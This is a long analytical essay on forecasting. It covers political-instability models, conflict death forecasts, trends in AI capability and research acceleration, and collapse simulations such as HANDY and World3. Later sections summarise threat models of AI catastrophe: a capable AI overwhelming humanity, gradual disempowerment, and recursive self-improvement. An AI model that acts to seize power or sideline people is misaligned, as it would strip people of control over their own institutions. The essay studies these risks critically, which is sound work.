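Onsets make up a quarter of the cases in the matched sample but fewer than 2% of country-years worldwide. The same error rates therefore produce far more false alarms for every onset caught when the model is applied worldwide. Goldstone and colleagues also ran the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, so the two settings can be compared directly.

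| | Matched sample | All countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 117 | 21 |
| Stable country-years | 351 | 1,225 |
| Share of cases that are onsets | 25% | 1.7% |
| Onsets caught | 94 (80%) | 18 (86%) |
| False alarms | 64 (18% of stable cases) | 233 (19% of stable cases) |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 59% | 7% |

In a typical year the model flagged about 25 countries, and one or two of them became unstable two years after the data it used. Alarms that are right 7% of the time are still useful, since random picks would be right only 1.7% of the time. But an official who read "over 80% accuracy" might have expected most of the alarms to be correct.

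Some of the 233 false alarms were probably just early. An alarm counts as correct only if the onset comes in the forecast year, so a country that is on the list for five years and has its civil war in the fifth produces four false alarms. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half the countries entering the top tenth of risk had an onset within five years. Their estimate comes from matched samples, which over-represent onsets, so the true share may be lower.

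The matched sample also contains a different mix of countries from the world as a whole. A country that became unstable three years after the observation could not serve as a control, which removed many borderline cases and made the task easier. Matching by region made the task harder, because the model couldn't use the fact that Africa had more onsets than Europe. These effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, since the model's error rates in the wider test were about the same as in the matched sample.

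### How far the test was out of sample

Goldstone and colleagues tested the model on 1995–2004 by simulating a forecast for each year. They re-estimated the coefficients each time using only data from earlier years, then ranked countries by risk based on their condition two years before. The forecast for 1995, for example, used onsets up to 1994 and country data from 1993. Of the 21 onsets in the ten years, 18 occurred in countries ranked in the top fifth and 14 in countries ranked in the top tenth.

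This imaginary analyst already knew which four variables to use. Goldstone and colleagues had chosen them using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets, so the test was out of sample for the coefficients but mostly not for the choice of variables. Someone working in 1994 might have picked income and population instead, as leading researchers did at the time.

Only four onsets were new to the researchers: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model placed three of them in the top fifth. Random guessing would do that well about 3% of the time, so the strictly fair part of the test was encouraging. But four cases are too few to establish an accuracy of 86%.

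### After the test

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model performed relatively poorly in the more recent period.

Some of the decline could be bad luck, because onsets are rare. Five more misses among the 21 onsets of 1995–2004 would have cut the model's hit rate from 86% to 62%.

Bowlsby and colleagues also looked at earlier decades and found that the model's predictive power had varied a good deal. It had peaked in 1995–2004, the period that Goldstone and colleagues used for validation.

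Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings, which began in 2010, did not account for the whole decline in the model's performance. The uprisings were a plausible cause because they struck autocracies, the regimes that the model rates as safest, and a single wave of revolts that spread from one country to the next could have ruined the score of a good model.

Selection must explain part of the drop in performance. Goldstone and colleagues tried many models and kept the one that best separated the onsets of instability in their data from the controls. A model chosen this way does well partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. But they selected the model on data going back to 1955, so selection should have inflated its performance in the 1970s as much as in the 1990s. It doesn't easily explain why performance peaked in the validation years, unless the researchers also preferred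 models that did well in that test, which outsiders can't check.

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Many new partial democracies emerged in the years after the Cold War, and a model that gives most weight to factional partial democracies suited that period. If later instability had other causes, a model with the same weights would assign high risk to the wrong countries.

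A model can also fail when the causes stay the same, if it measures them indirectly. Suppose governments fall mainly because they lose a foreign patron. In the 1990s, many governments that had lost Soviet or American support also held hurried elections, so regime type would have been a good proxy for the loss of a patron. If governments ten years later lost their patrons without holding elections, regime type would no longer be a good proxy. The forecasting record would look the same as if the causes had changed, but the remedy would be a better variable rather than newer data.

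The two possibilities are hard to separate with so few onsets, but either would weaken the argument Goldstone and colleagues based on the forecasts. They concluded that political institutions matter more than economics or demography, and found this hopeful because governments can reform institutions faster than they can change a country's income or terrain. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against treating accurate prediction as proof of a mechanism. By the same reasoning, the failure after 2004 doesn't prove that factionalism is harmless.

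Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with two models from outside the Task Force, one of nonviolent uprisings, which Chenoweth herself had helped to build, and one of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues. Because all three models had similar problems, bad luck in one team's search is a less likely explanation, though researchers in this field use many of the same variables and could share a mistake.

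### Would newer data help?

If causes change over time, the natural response is to rely less on old data. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, predicting the same outcome as the Task Force. They needed a new model anyway, because the original could not produce forecasts without a measure of state-led discrimination that nobody had updated since 2009. Their model uses regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability.

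Training the model on more past years improved its accuracy up to about 16 or 17 years, after which accuracy levelled off. At the average rate in the data, 17 years contain only about 44 onsets of instability worldwide. A modeller who wants more cases has to include earlier years, when the causes may have been different.

Baillie and colleagues chose their variables using forecasts made from 1975 to 1999 and kept the years from 2000 to 2015 for a separate test. They scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold for raising an alarm falls. Random guessing would score about 0.02, because the base rate is 2%. The one-year model scored 0.11 in the earlier period and 0.078 in the later one, and the two-year model fell from 0.12 to 0.084.

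They take this as a sign that the models aren't overfitted, because the later scores lie within the 95% intervals from the earlier period. For the one-year model, though, that interval runs from 0.04 to 0.18, so the score could have fallen by more than half and stayed inside it. But some of the decline may be due to instability having become less common, since this score falls when events become rarer, even if the model ranks countries just as well as before.

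Using only three variables seems to have helped. Baillie and colleagues also used an automatic method to select from all the candidate variables. It kept 11 on average, with a different set on each run, and scored 0.038 on one-year forecasts in the later period, half the three-variable model's score.

The model gives modest probabilities even when it works. For the Central African Republic in 2002, the two-year model gave a 30% chance of instability, with an interval from 20% to 43%. A rebel leader seized power the following year. The model gave Ivory Coast a 10% chance in 2000, and civil war began there in 2002.

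### Forecasting deaths month by month

Conflict forecasters have since moved from yearly onsets to monthly death tolls. ViEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict for countries and for small squares on a map. Its organizers have also held two public competitions. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of battle deaths. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper from an entrant in the second, describes the task as predicting a probability distribution for the deaths in each country in each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

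The teams had to submit these forecasts before the events, so nobody could choose variables based on the outcomes. Forecasting this way is a much stricter test than the Task Force's rolling exercise.

The organizers also set simple forecasting rules for the entrants to beat (*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, 2024). One predicts no deaths anywhere. Another predicts that deaths in every month of the forecast will stay at the level of April 2024, the last observed month. A third, "conflictology", treats each of a country's monthly death tolls from the past 12 months as equally likely to recur.

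These rules are hard to beat because both peace and war tend to last. Most countries have no battle deaths in most months, so a forecast of zero is usually exactly right. Where there is a war, last month's toll is a fair guide to next month's. A more sophisticated model can gain an advantage mainly at the turning points, when a war starts, ends or suddenly gets worse. Those months are rare, and they are the ones governments most want to know about. The Task Force model could not rely on persistence in this way, because it left out countries with ongoing conflicts.

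Conflictology also handles uncertainty better than "no change". For "no change", the organizers turn the last observed toll into a distribution with a standard formula, the Poisson. If a country had 40 deaths in the last month, the formula puts nearly all the probability between about 20 and 60. Monthly tolls in wars vary more than that, and a country with 40 deaths in one month may have had none the month before and 300 the month before that. Conflictology allows for such swings because it takes its range from the past year's tolls. The organizers added Conflictology late, on the advice of the scoring committee, after one of the competing teams had entered a forecast based on the same idea.

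### Where the AI trend lines bent

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly extended past trends, which applies the "no change" rule to a rate of growth. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

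Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's AI time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, METR published a new version of the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months and says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

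The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising faster at about the same time. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

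| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change dated to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 to 4.5 months | 2024–25 |
| Epoch index, earlier estimate | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| Epoch index, September 2026 estimate | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |

Extending the old 6-point line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, slightly less than OpenAI's o3 reached in April 2025. The actual record was 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just set. The error was already visible in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored nearly 143 and the top of the 90% interval around the old line was about 139.

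The new line may also be too low already. Epoch's fit used record-setting models up to June 2026 and projected 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 174 is just inside the top of that interval, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes it as above the earlier trend, but one score doesn't establish a new trend. Epoch has also changed the index's statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the comparison is fair only if the projection and the score use the same version.

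A forecast that allowed for faster growth also soon looked too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had raised her estimate in case growth had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours. From there, doubling every seven months would give about 32 hours by December, and doubling every four months would give nearly 70.

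### How much of the bend is in the ruler

A change in slope can come from the measuring instrument. METR's estimate for that model had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the available tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR's newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

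The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

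Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems had passed the easier range by early 2025, when o3 reached about 110 minutes. If Fithian is right, some of the earlier growth in the time horizon was easy to achieve, and the speed-up since then is, if anything, larger than it looks.

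Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test much like the Task Force's. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, scored them on the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't settle on a growth rate. On the fourth measure, an unusual machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

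The winning curve has the same weakness as the Task Force's four variables, because the researchers already knew when reasoning models had arrived when they put a break there. Nobody could have proposed that curve in early 2024, and the forecast people had then was the 6-point line. Epoch also notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

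### When AI does the research

A time trend leaves out the causes of AI progress, so it works only as long as those causes keep growing at their usual pace. Until recently, the main ones were computing power and the number of human researchers. If AI systems take over the research, research labor will start to depend on AI progress itself.

There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors,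 less than a year away.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist proposes a rival interpretation using only public data, by splitting the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace both times, it would now be improving at four times the original rate, and it isn't. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

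The instability model raised the same puzzle, since a change in the causes and a flaw in how the data are grouped can produce the same bend. Later data can help tell the two explanations apart. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning, its progress should now continue in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper, and other companies with equally good coding systems should speed up too. So far there is little data. Epoch's fit includes 13 record-setting models since September 2024, and only six of them came out after October 2025.

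How steep the line could get depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) breaks into stages in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI provides more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. The loop could weaken at any stage. Extra researchers are of little use without computing power for their experiments, and each advance may be harder to find than the one before.

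Suppose the index starts out rising 14 points a year, and every 14-point gain doubles the available research labour. The table gives the total gain in points in three cases. In the first, research gets harder at the same rate, so each further 14 points needs twice the effort. In the second, research gets no harder, but a shortage of computing power stops it from going faster than twice its original speed. In the third, there is no obstacle.

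| | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Computing power limits speed | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| No obstacle | 14 | 28 | No finite limit |

A forecaster who fits a line after a year sees the same 14 points in all three cases. After 18 months the forecaster can rule out one case but can't tell the harmless-looking bend from the explosive one, which by then has only six months left. In the case where research gets harder, AI could be doing nearly all the work while the trend stays straight. So neither a steady trend nor a steeper one proves whether humans are still in charge of the research.

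Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but that one could still appear later. He greatly changed his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that this leads to runaway growth. That seems sensible, because the speed-up so far is better evidence of what AI can do now than of what will limit it next.

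Measuring the separate stages could reveal a change before it shows in the overall trend. In METR's November update, models did much worse at tasks that call for research judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. While that remains true, people have to decide which experiments are worth running, and their time may limit how fast the loop runs. If models begin to produce useful designs while the overall trend is still straight, forecasters would have a reason to stop extrapolating the trend before it bends.

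## Feedback, overshoot and diminishing returns in simulations of decline

AI that speeds up AI research might still not cause runaway progress, because each advance could be harder to find than the last. Tainter based a general theory of collapse on diminishing returns of this kind and applied it to everything a society does to solve its problems.

A society in trouble usually adds another tax office, a larger army or a new class of specialists. It seldom scraps what it has, so the upkeep grows. People also tend to try the cheapest and most useful solutions first, so each addition brings less benefit than the last. Roman recounts that Rome's early conquests brought in so much money that the state stopped taxing its citizens, but later wars with Germanic tribes cost more than they brought in.

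Suppose C units of complexity bring a total benefit of 20C − C². Five units bring 75, ten bring 100, and fifteen bring 75. A society that dropped from fifteen units to five by breaking up into simpler parts would save the upkeep of ten units and lose no benefit. Tainter thinks collapse becomes likely in this range, because people no longer find the state worth paying for and it has no reserves left for the next emergency.

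The theory has an advantage over explanations that blame a single disaster, because exhausted reserves might explain why a society fell to a kind of disaster it had survived many times before. Minoan Crete rebuilt its palaces after several earthquakes, and Rome held off its neighbours for centuries, so earthquakes and hostile neighbours alone can't explain why these societies eventually fell.

### What falling returns predict

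Falling returns are easy to find. In 1958 the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers as in 1946, and three times as much money, to produce the same number of patent applications. Drug research became about 100 times less efficient between 1950 and 2010. The United States did not collapse, so falling returns alone are a poor warning sign. A proper test would check whether returns fell further or faster in societies that collapsed than in similar ones that survived. It would need long series of costs and benefits, which historians have for very few ancient states.

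Tainter's argument also implies that ordinary people should often be no worse off after a collapse, since they no longer pay for a state that had stopped being worth its cost. Archaeologists could check this by examining skeletons for height and signs of malnutrition.

The theory is much weaker at predicting when a society will collapse. Rome had negative returns for some 400 years before it collapsed, and a new source of energy or a major invention can restore high returns at any point. A society's continued survival therefore doesn't refute the theory.

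Ugo Bardi and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify Tainter's argument. They modelled a society as a chain of energy stocks, in which a natural resource feeds the economy and the economy feeds a "bureaucracy" whose size represents complexity. Some of their runs decline fast enough to count as collapse, and production and complexity have the kind of curved relationship that Tainter described. This shows that the argument is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the argument is true, because the modelled society is also using up its resource and Tainter didn't accept resource depletion as a sufficient explanation.

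### HANDY: collapse from overuse and from inequality

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, started from a standard model of wolves and rabbits, with people as the wolves and nature as the rabbits. They added stored wealth and an elite that lives off other people's work. The model has four equations, for commoners (C), elites (E), nature (Y) and wealth (W):

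dC/dt = (β_C − α_C) × C

dE/dt = (β_E − α_E) × E

dY/dt = γY(λ − Y) − δCY

dW/dt = δCY − (consumption by commoners) − (consumption by elites)

Here β and α are birth and death rates. Nature regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum of λ. Only commoners produce wealth, and δ sets how fast each of them uses up nature. While stored wealth lasts, each commoner receives a subsistence wage and each elite receives κ times as much. When wealth runs low, all payments shrink in the same proportion. A group's death rate rises from 1% a year towards 7% as its members' pay falls below subsistence. With κ at 100, elite pay stays above subsistence until payments have shrunk to a hundredth of their normal level.

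In a society without elites, the outcome depends on δ. At the best value, population climbs smoothly to the most that nature can support, 75,000 people with the standard settings. At 2.5 times that value, population overshoots the sustainable level and swings up and down before settling at a lower one. At four times the best value, it booms and crashes repeatedly, and at 5.5 times, people use up nature completely and die out. Stored wealth makes the crash worse because people can live on savings and keep multiplying after nature has begun to fail.

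Inequality can cause collapse even at the best value of δ. With a birth rate of 3%, the number of commoners levels off when their pay falls to two-thirds of subsistence, because deaths then match births. Elites still receive 67 times subsistence, so only 1% of them die each year and their population grows by 2%. Motesharrei and colleagues start their run with 100 commoners and 0.001 elites. By year 500 there are about 20 elites, who consume as much as 2,000 commoners. At the same growth rate, about 1,050 elites would consume as much as 105,000 commoners by year 700, which is more than nature can support. The commoners starve first, production stops, and then the elites starve while nature recovers.

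The assumptions make this result unavoidable. Elites never become commoners, and the ratio of elite to commoner pay never changes. If both classes have the same birth rate, the equations have no steady state even when elites receive only 1% more than commoners. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge the fixed pay ratio as a limitation. The lack of social mobility matters just as much, because in structural-demographic theory downward mobility eventually thins out the elite.

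Another run shows an unequal society that survives. It sets κ at 10, the elite birth rate at 2% and the commoners' birth rate at 6.5%. Population settles, and the paper describes this as a soft landing to an optimal equilibrium, where "optimal" refers only to the number of people. But the equations imply that commoners then live on a twelfth of the subsistence wage and that 6.5% of them die each year, which means a life expectancy of about 15 years.

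The main criticism of HANDY is that it was not fitted to any society. It measures nature and wealth in an invented unit, the "eco-dollar", for which no records exist. The HANDY paper responds that the model is meant for "thought experiments" and not for actual cases. That is a fair defence of the claim that inequality could destroy a society with these rules. But the paper also makes claims about actual cases, which need data. It attributes the Maya collapse to inequality and Easter Island's to overuse, and describes the unequal runs as the closest to today's world.

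Other small models have the same difficulty. Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, model factions that either accept the political order or rebel at a cost. Influence gathers at the top until one rebellion sets off a cascade. Lacking precise data, they varied their assumptions to see whether the cycle persisted. This can show that a result doesn't depend on one assumed value, but not that real states behave this way. Historians could, however, check their claim that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power.

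In *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) compared the shape of their results with historical records. In their model, people copy popular opinions from their neighbours and never return to an old one. Changes of opinion accelerate as a new view takes over, then decline in a roughly straight line, and the modellers tuned no parameters to produce this pattern. Chinese records of internal wars have a similar shape, but in the sparser European records unrest clusters only weakly or not at all. Many other processes could produce the same shape, so the match is only modest support for the model.

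### The loops in World3

World3 is far larger than HANDY and has been tested over a much longer period. Researchers at MIT built it for the Club of Rome, a group of economists and scientists concerned with global problems, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model has 16 main variables and 80 fixed parameters, and it runs from 1900 to 2100. Meadows, Randers and Meadows, who led the project's later editions, say the model is complex but its basic structure is easy to understand.

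*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies two loops that drive growth in the World3 model. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and investment builds industrial capital that makes further investment possible. Other loops hold growth back. As mines and wells run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for farms, schools, hospitals and new factories. Pollution builds up and, after a delay, harms health and crops. The delays cause overshoot, because population and industry keep growing for years after they have done the damage that will stop them.

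The modellers ran World3 under different assumptions and presented the results as scenarios, not forecasts. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, examined four of them:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out |
| BAU2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | BAU2 plus exceptionally fast technological progress | Decline from the rising cost of technology, but no collapse |
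| Stabilized world (SW) | CT plus smaller families and a chosen limit on industrial output | Population levels off and welfare stays high |

If resource use grows by 3% a year, cumulative use doubles about every 23 years, so doubling the resource stock makes it last only about 23 years longer. Pollution keeps building up during those extra years.

The economist William Nordhaus attacked this style of modelling in 1973 as "measurement without data". He was writing about World2, a smaller model by Jay Forrester from which the MIT team developed World3. He objected that Forrester had drawn curves linking population, capital and pollution without estimating them from evidence. In 1992 Nordhaus argued that the updated World3 gave too little weight to technological progress.

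The economist Robert Solow argued that scarce resources become expensive, which pushes companies to use less of them or find substitutes. World3 has no such price mechanism. The modellers did account for technology, and they pointed to the CT scenario, in which decline comes even with very rapid technological progress. But they chose what the technology would cost and how long it would take to work, so the scenario can't show whether real technology would be enough to prevent decline.

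Other critics were wrong about the book. Many dismissed it because resources had not run out by 1990, but the turning points in all its scenarios come after 2000.

### Agreement before the scenarios diverge

Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with observed data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best of the three he examined. These were out-of-sample tests, because the modellers had fixed the scenarios decades earlier. But by Resilience's account, industrial output in that scenario starts to fall only in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, so Turner could test its growth phase but not its collapse. The other two scenarios assumed sweeping changes in technology or policy, so their worse fit is unsurprising.

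Herrington compared the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, ending between 2015 and 2020. The comprehensive technology scenario (CT) was the closest match for seven variables, business as usual with doubled resources (BAU2) for six, business as usual (BAU) for four and stabilized world (SW) for three. A tie counted for each tied scenario. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, she wrote that she could not name another model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead.

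The model she tested had a shorter record than that suggests. Its makers had last recalibrated it to data up to 1990, and she scaled several of the real series to match the model around that time. The larger problem is that the scenarios had diverged so little. The table shows how far, in percent, each scenario was above or below the real figure at the end of the data.

| Variable | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
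|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Birth rate | −17 | −10 | −10 | −22 |
| Death rate | +15 | +8 | +6 | +11 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | +15 | +19 | +18 | +13 |

BAU2 ends in collapse and CT does not, yet their errors differ by at most two percentage points on each of the ten variables. Herrington counted a value as close if it was within 20% of the real one, a margin ten times the largest gap between the two scenarios. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, and their good match to the data is almost no evidence for or against collapse. Even SW's errors are within 13 points of BAU's on every variable.

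In *Update to Limits to Growth*, the master's thesis she wrote under her earlier name, Branderhorst (2020) warns that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking of the scenarios. The ranking depended heavily on recent rates of change, which are unstable. For every scenario, the error in the death rate's rate of change was over 100% in the thesis but at most 12% in her later article.

A turning point appears first in the rates of change. In all four scenarios, food per person was already falling, while the actual supply was rising. In BAU, the original collapse scenario, human welfare was also falling and industrial output per person had almost stopped growing, but in reality both were still rising. Herrington points out that small real changes inflate the percentage errors in these rates, though they don't alter the direction of a trend. The data mostly counted against BAU where the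 scenarios had begun to diverge.

A scenario's assumptions can be checked as well as its results. CT assumed that pollution emissions would be 10% below their 2000 level by 2020, but carbon dioxide emissions rose. CT matched most often even though this assumption had not come true, which is another sign that the match meant little.

World3's forecasts should also be compared with naive baselines. A straight line through the United Nations' population figures for 1970 and 1990 gives 7.77 billion people for 2020, within half a percent of the UN estimate of 7.79 billion. All four World3 scenarios were at least 5% too low. Extending the percentage growth rate of those twenty years gives 9.2 billion, which is 18% too high, so World3 was less accurate than linear extrapolation but more accurate than assuming a constant growth rate.

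*Looking to the Future with 2020 Hindsight* claims more broadly that the world has stayed within the envelope of the twelve original scenarios and most resembles the pollution crisis. That envelope runs from stability to collapse, so many different outcomes would fall within it. The paper predicts a collapse in well-being as the climate warms, but not in global population or GDP.

### The 2023 recalibration

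Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 to recent data. Their algorithm varied 35 parameters, one at a time, to reduce the gap between the model and eight data series covering up to fifty years. The total error fell by 18% compared with the business-as-usual (BAU) run. In the new run, industrial output peaks around the present, and resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

An algorithm with 35 numbers to adjust will almost certainly improve the overall fit. Even so, the fit became worse for three of the eight series (food, resources and human welfare), and the error for welfare doubled. Some of the new values, which were chosen to reduce the error and not based on observation, are also implausible. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which means more workers than people of working age. The delay before pollution causes harm rose from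 20 years to 116.

The timing of this collapse depends on the size of the resource stock, which the data barely constrain. For resources, Nebel and colleagues compared the model with growth in fossil fuel use, which is weak evidence of how much remains in the ground. When they started the search at twice the original stock, it ended at a value between the original and the doubled one, and the fit was slightly better than when they started at the original stock.

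All the parameter sets they tried led to overshoot and collapse, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But they changed only the parameters and kept the equations that produce overshoot, so the search couldn't have shown whether those equations were wrong. The comparison with the older scenarios is also inconclusive, since BAU fit the data only slightly better than BAU2 (errors of 0.332 and 0.347), the reverse of Herrington's ranking.

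Nebel and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the date of the peak. They also regard the model's connections as valid only while the variables are rising, because people would reorganize their economies during a collapse. That seems right, so fifty years of good agreement between the model and the data would still be little evidence about the fall. If world industrial output is still growing in 2031, this version of World3 will have been wrong about the timing, and its defenders should say so instead of moving the peak again.

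### Gradual accounts of AI catastrophe

Some accounts of AI catastrophe have the same form as these simulations, with slow changes in linked systems instead of a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very capable AI system overwhelms humanity in a single event, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they wear down a society's ability to recover, until the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived. This is close to Tainter's idea of exhausted reserves.

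*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need weakens if AI can do the work. Organizations that rely less on people then outcompete the others, and can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in ways that speed up the change. People could lose control this way even if no AI system seizes power.

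Both papers argue in words and don't measure the strength of the loops, on which the outcome depends. Suppose AI adoption gives its owners more influence, they use it to loosen the rules, and looser rules bring more adoption. If each step passes on 90% of the change, a full round passes on 73%, and the total change levels off at 3.7 times the initial push. If each step passes on 105%, every round is 16% larger than the last and the change never levels off. An arrow diagram looks the same in both cases, and few social scientists can measure such effects to within 15%.

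The World3 comparisons also show that a test of these accounts could easily mislead. A future in which AI makes people richer and freer would at first look much like one in which it disempowers them, because both begin with more AI in offices, ministries and newsrooms. Rising use therefore doesn't help distinguish them. Researchers could learn more by checking whether states or cities pay less attention to voters as they come to depend on AI companies for revenue instead of on taxes from wages.

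### Displaced professionals

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin uses structural-demographic theory to treat AI as a cause of political instability. He starts with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. This had no political consequences because horses have no social power. Workers without degrees have some power but usually need leaders from the elite. Displacing lawyers and other professionals, who know how to organize, would add to elite overproduction and supply those leaders.

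The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About half of new law graduates' reported salaries cluster around $60,000 and about a quarter around $190,000, with almost none in between. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and expects a severe shock to social stability within a decade or so. In reply to a reader, he agrees that the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group is now falling, which favors stability, but he considers this a less important cause.

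He expects displaced professionals to be dangerous, while Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that people whose work nobody needs will lose their leverage. Both could be right at different times, with a decade of unrest followed by a quiet loss of influence. In that case, a return to calm would be a bad sign, although it might appear as an improvement in PSI.

The PSI equations can't yet represent Turchin's argument about AI. They calculate elite numbers from the relative wage of production workers and count only government jobs as elite positions. A law firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would not change the index. If AI raised GDP per person by 10% and left workers' pay unchanged, the relative wage would fall and the equations would add new elites every year, even if AI were putting professionals out of work.

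Economists also disagree about what AI will do to professionals. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does a lawyer's routine work, the job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it does the difficult work, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. Law graduates could be frustrated in either case, because they are shut out of the profession or because they enter it at lower pay. A model that simply adds "displaced professionals" would not distinguish between these outcomes.

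Autor has also argued that AI could enable many more workers to do tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts, and so help rebuild the middle class. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, likewise describe both mass unemployment among professionals and widespread prosperity as possible scenarios. If Autor's hope came true, relative wages would rise and AI would lower PSI.

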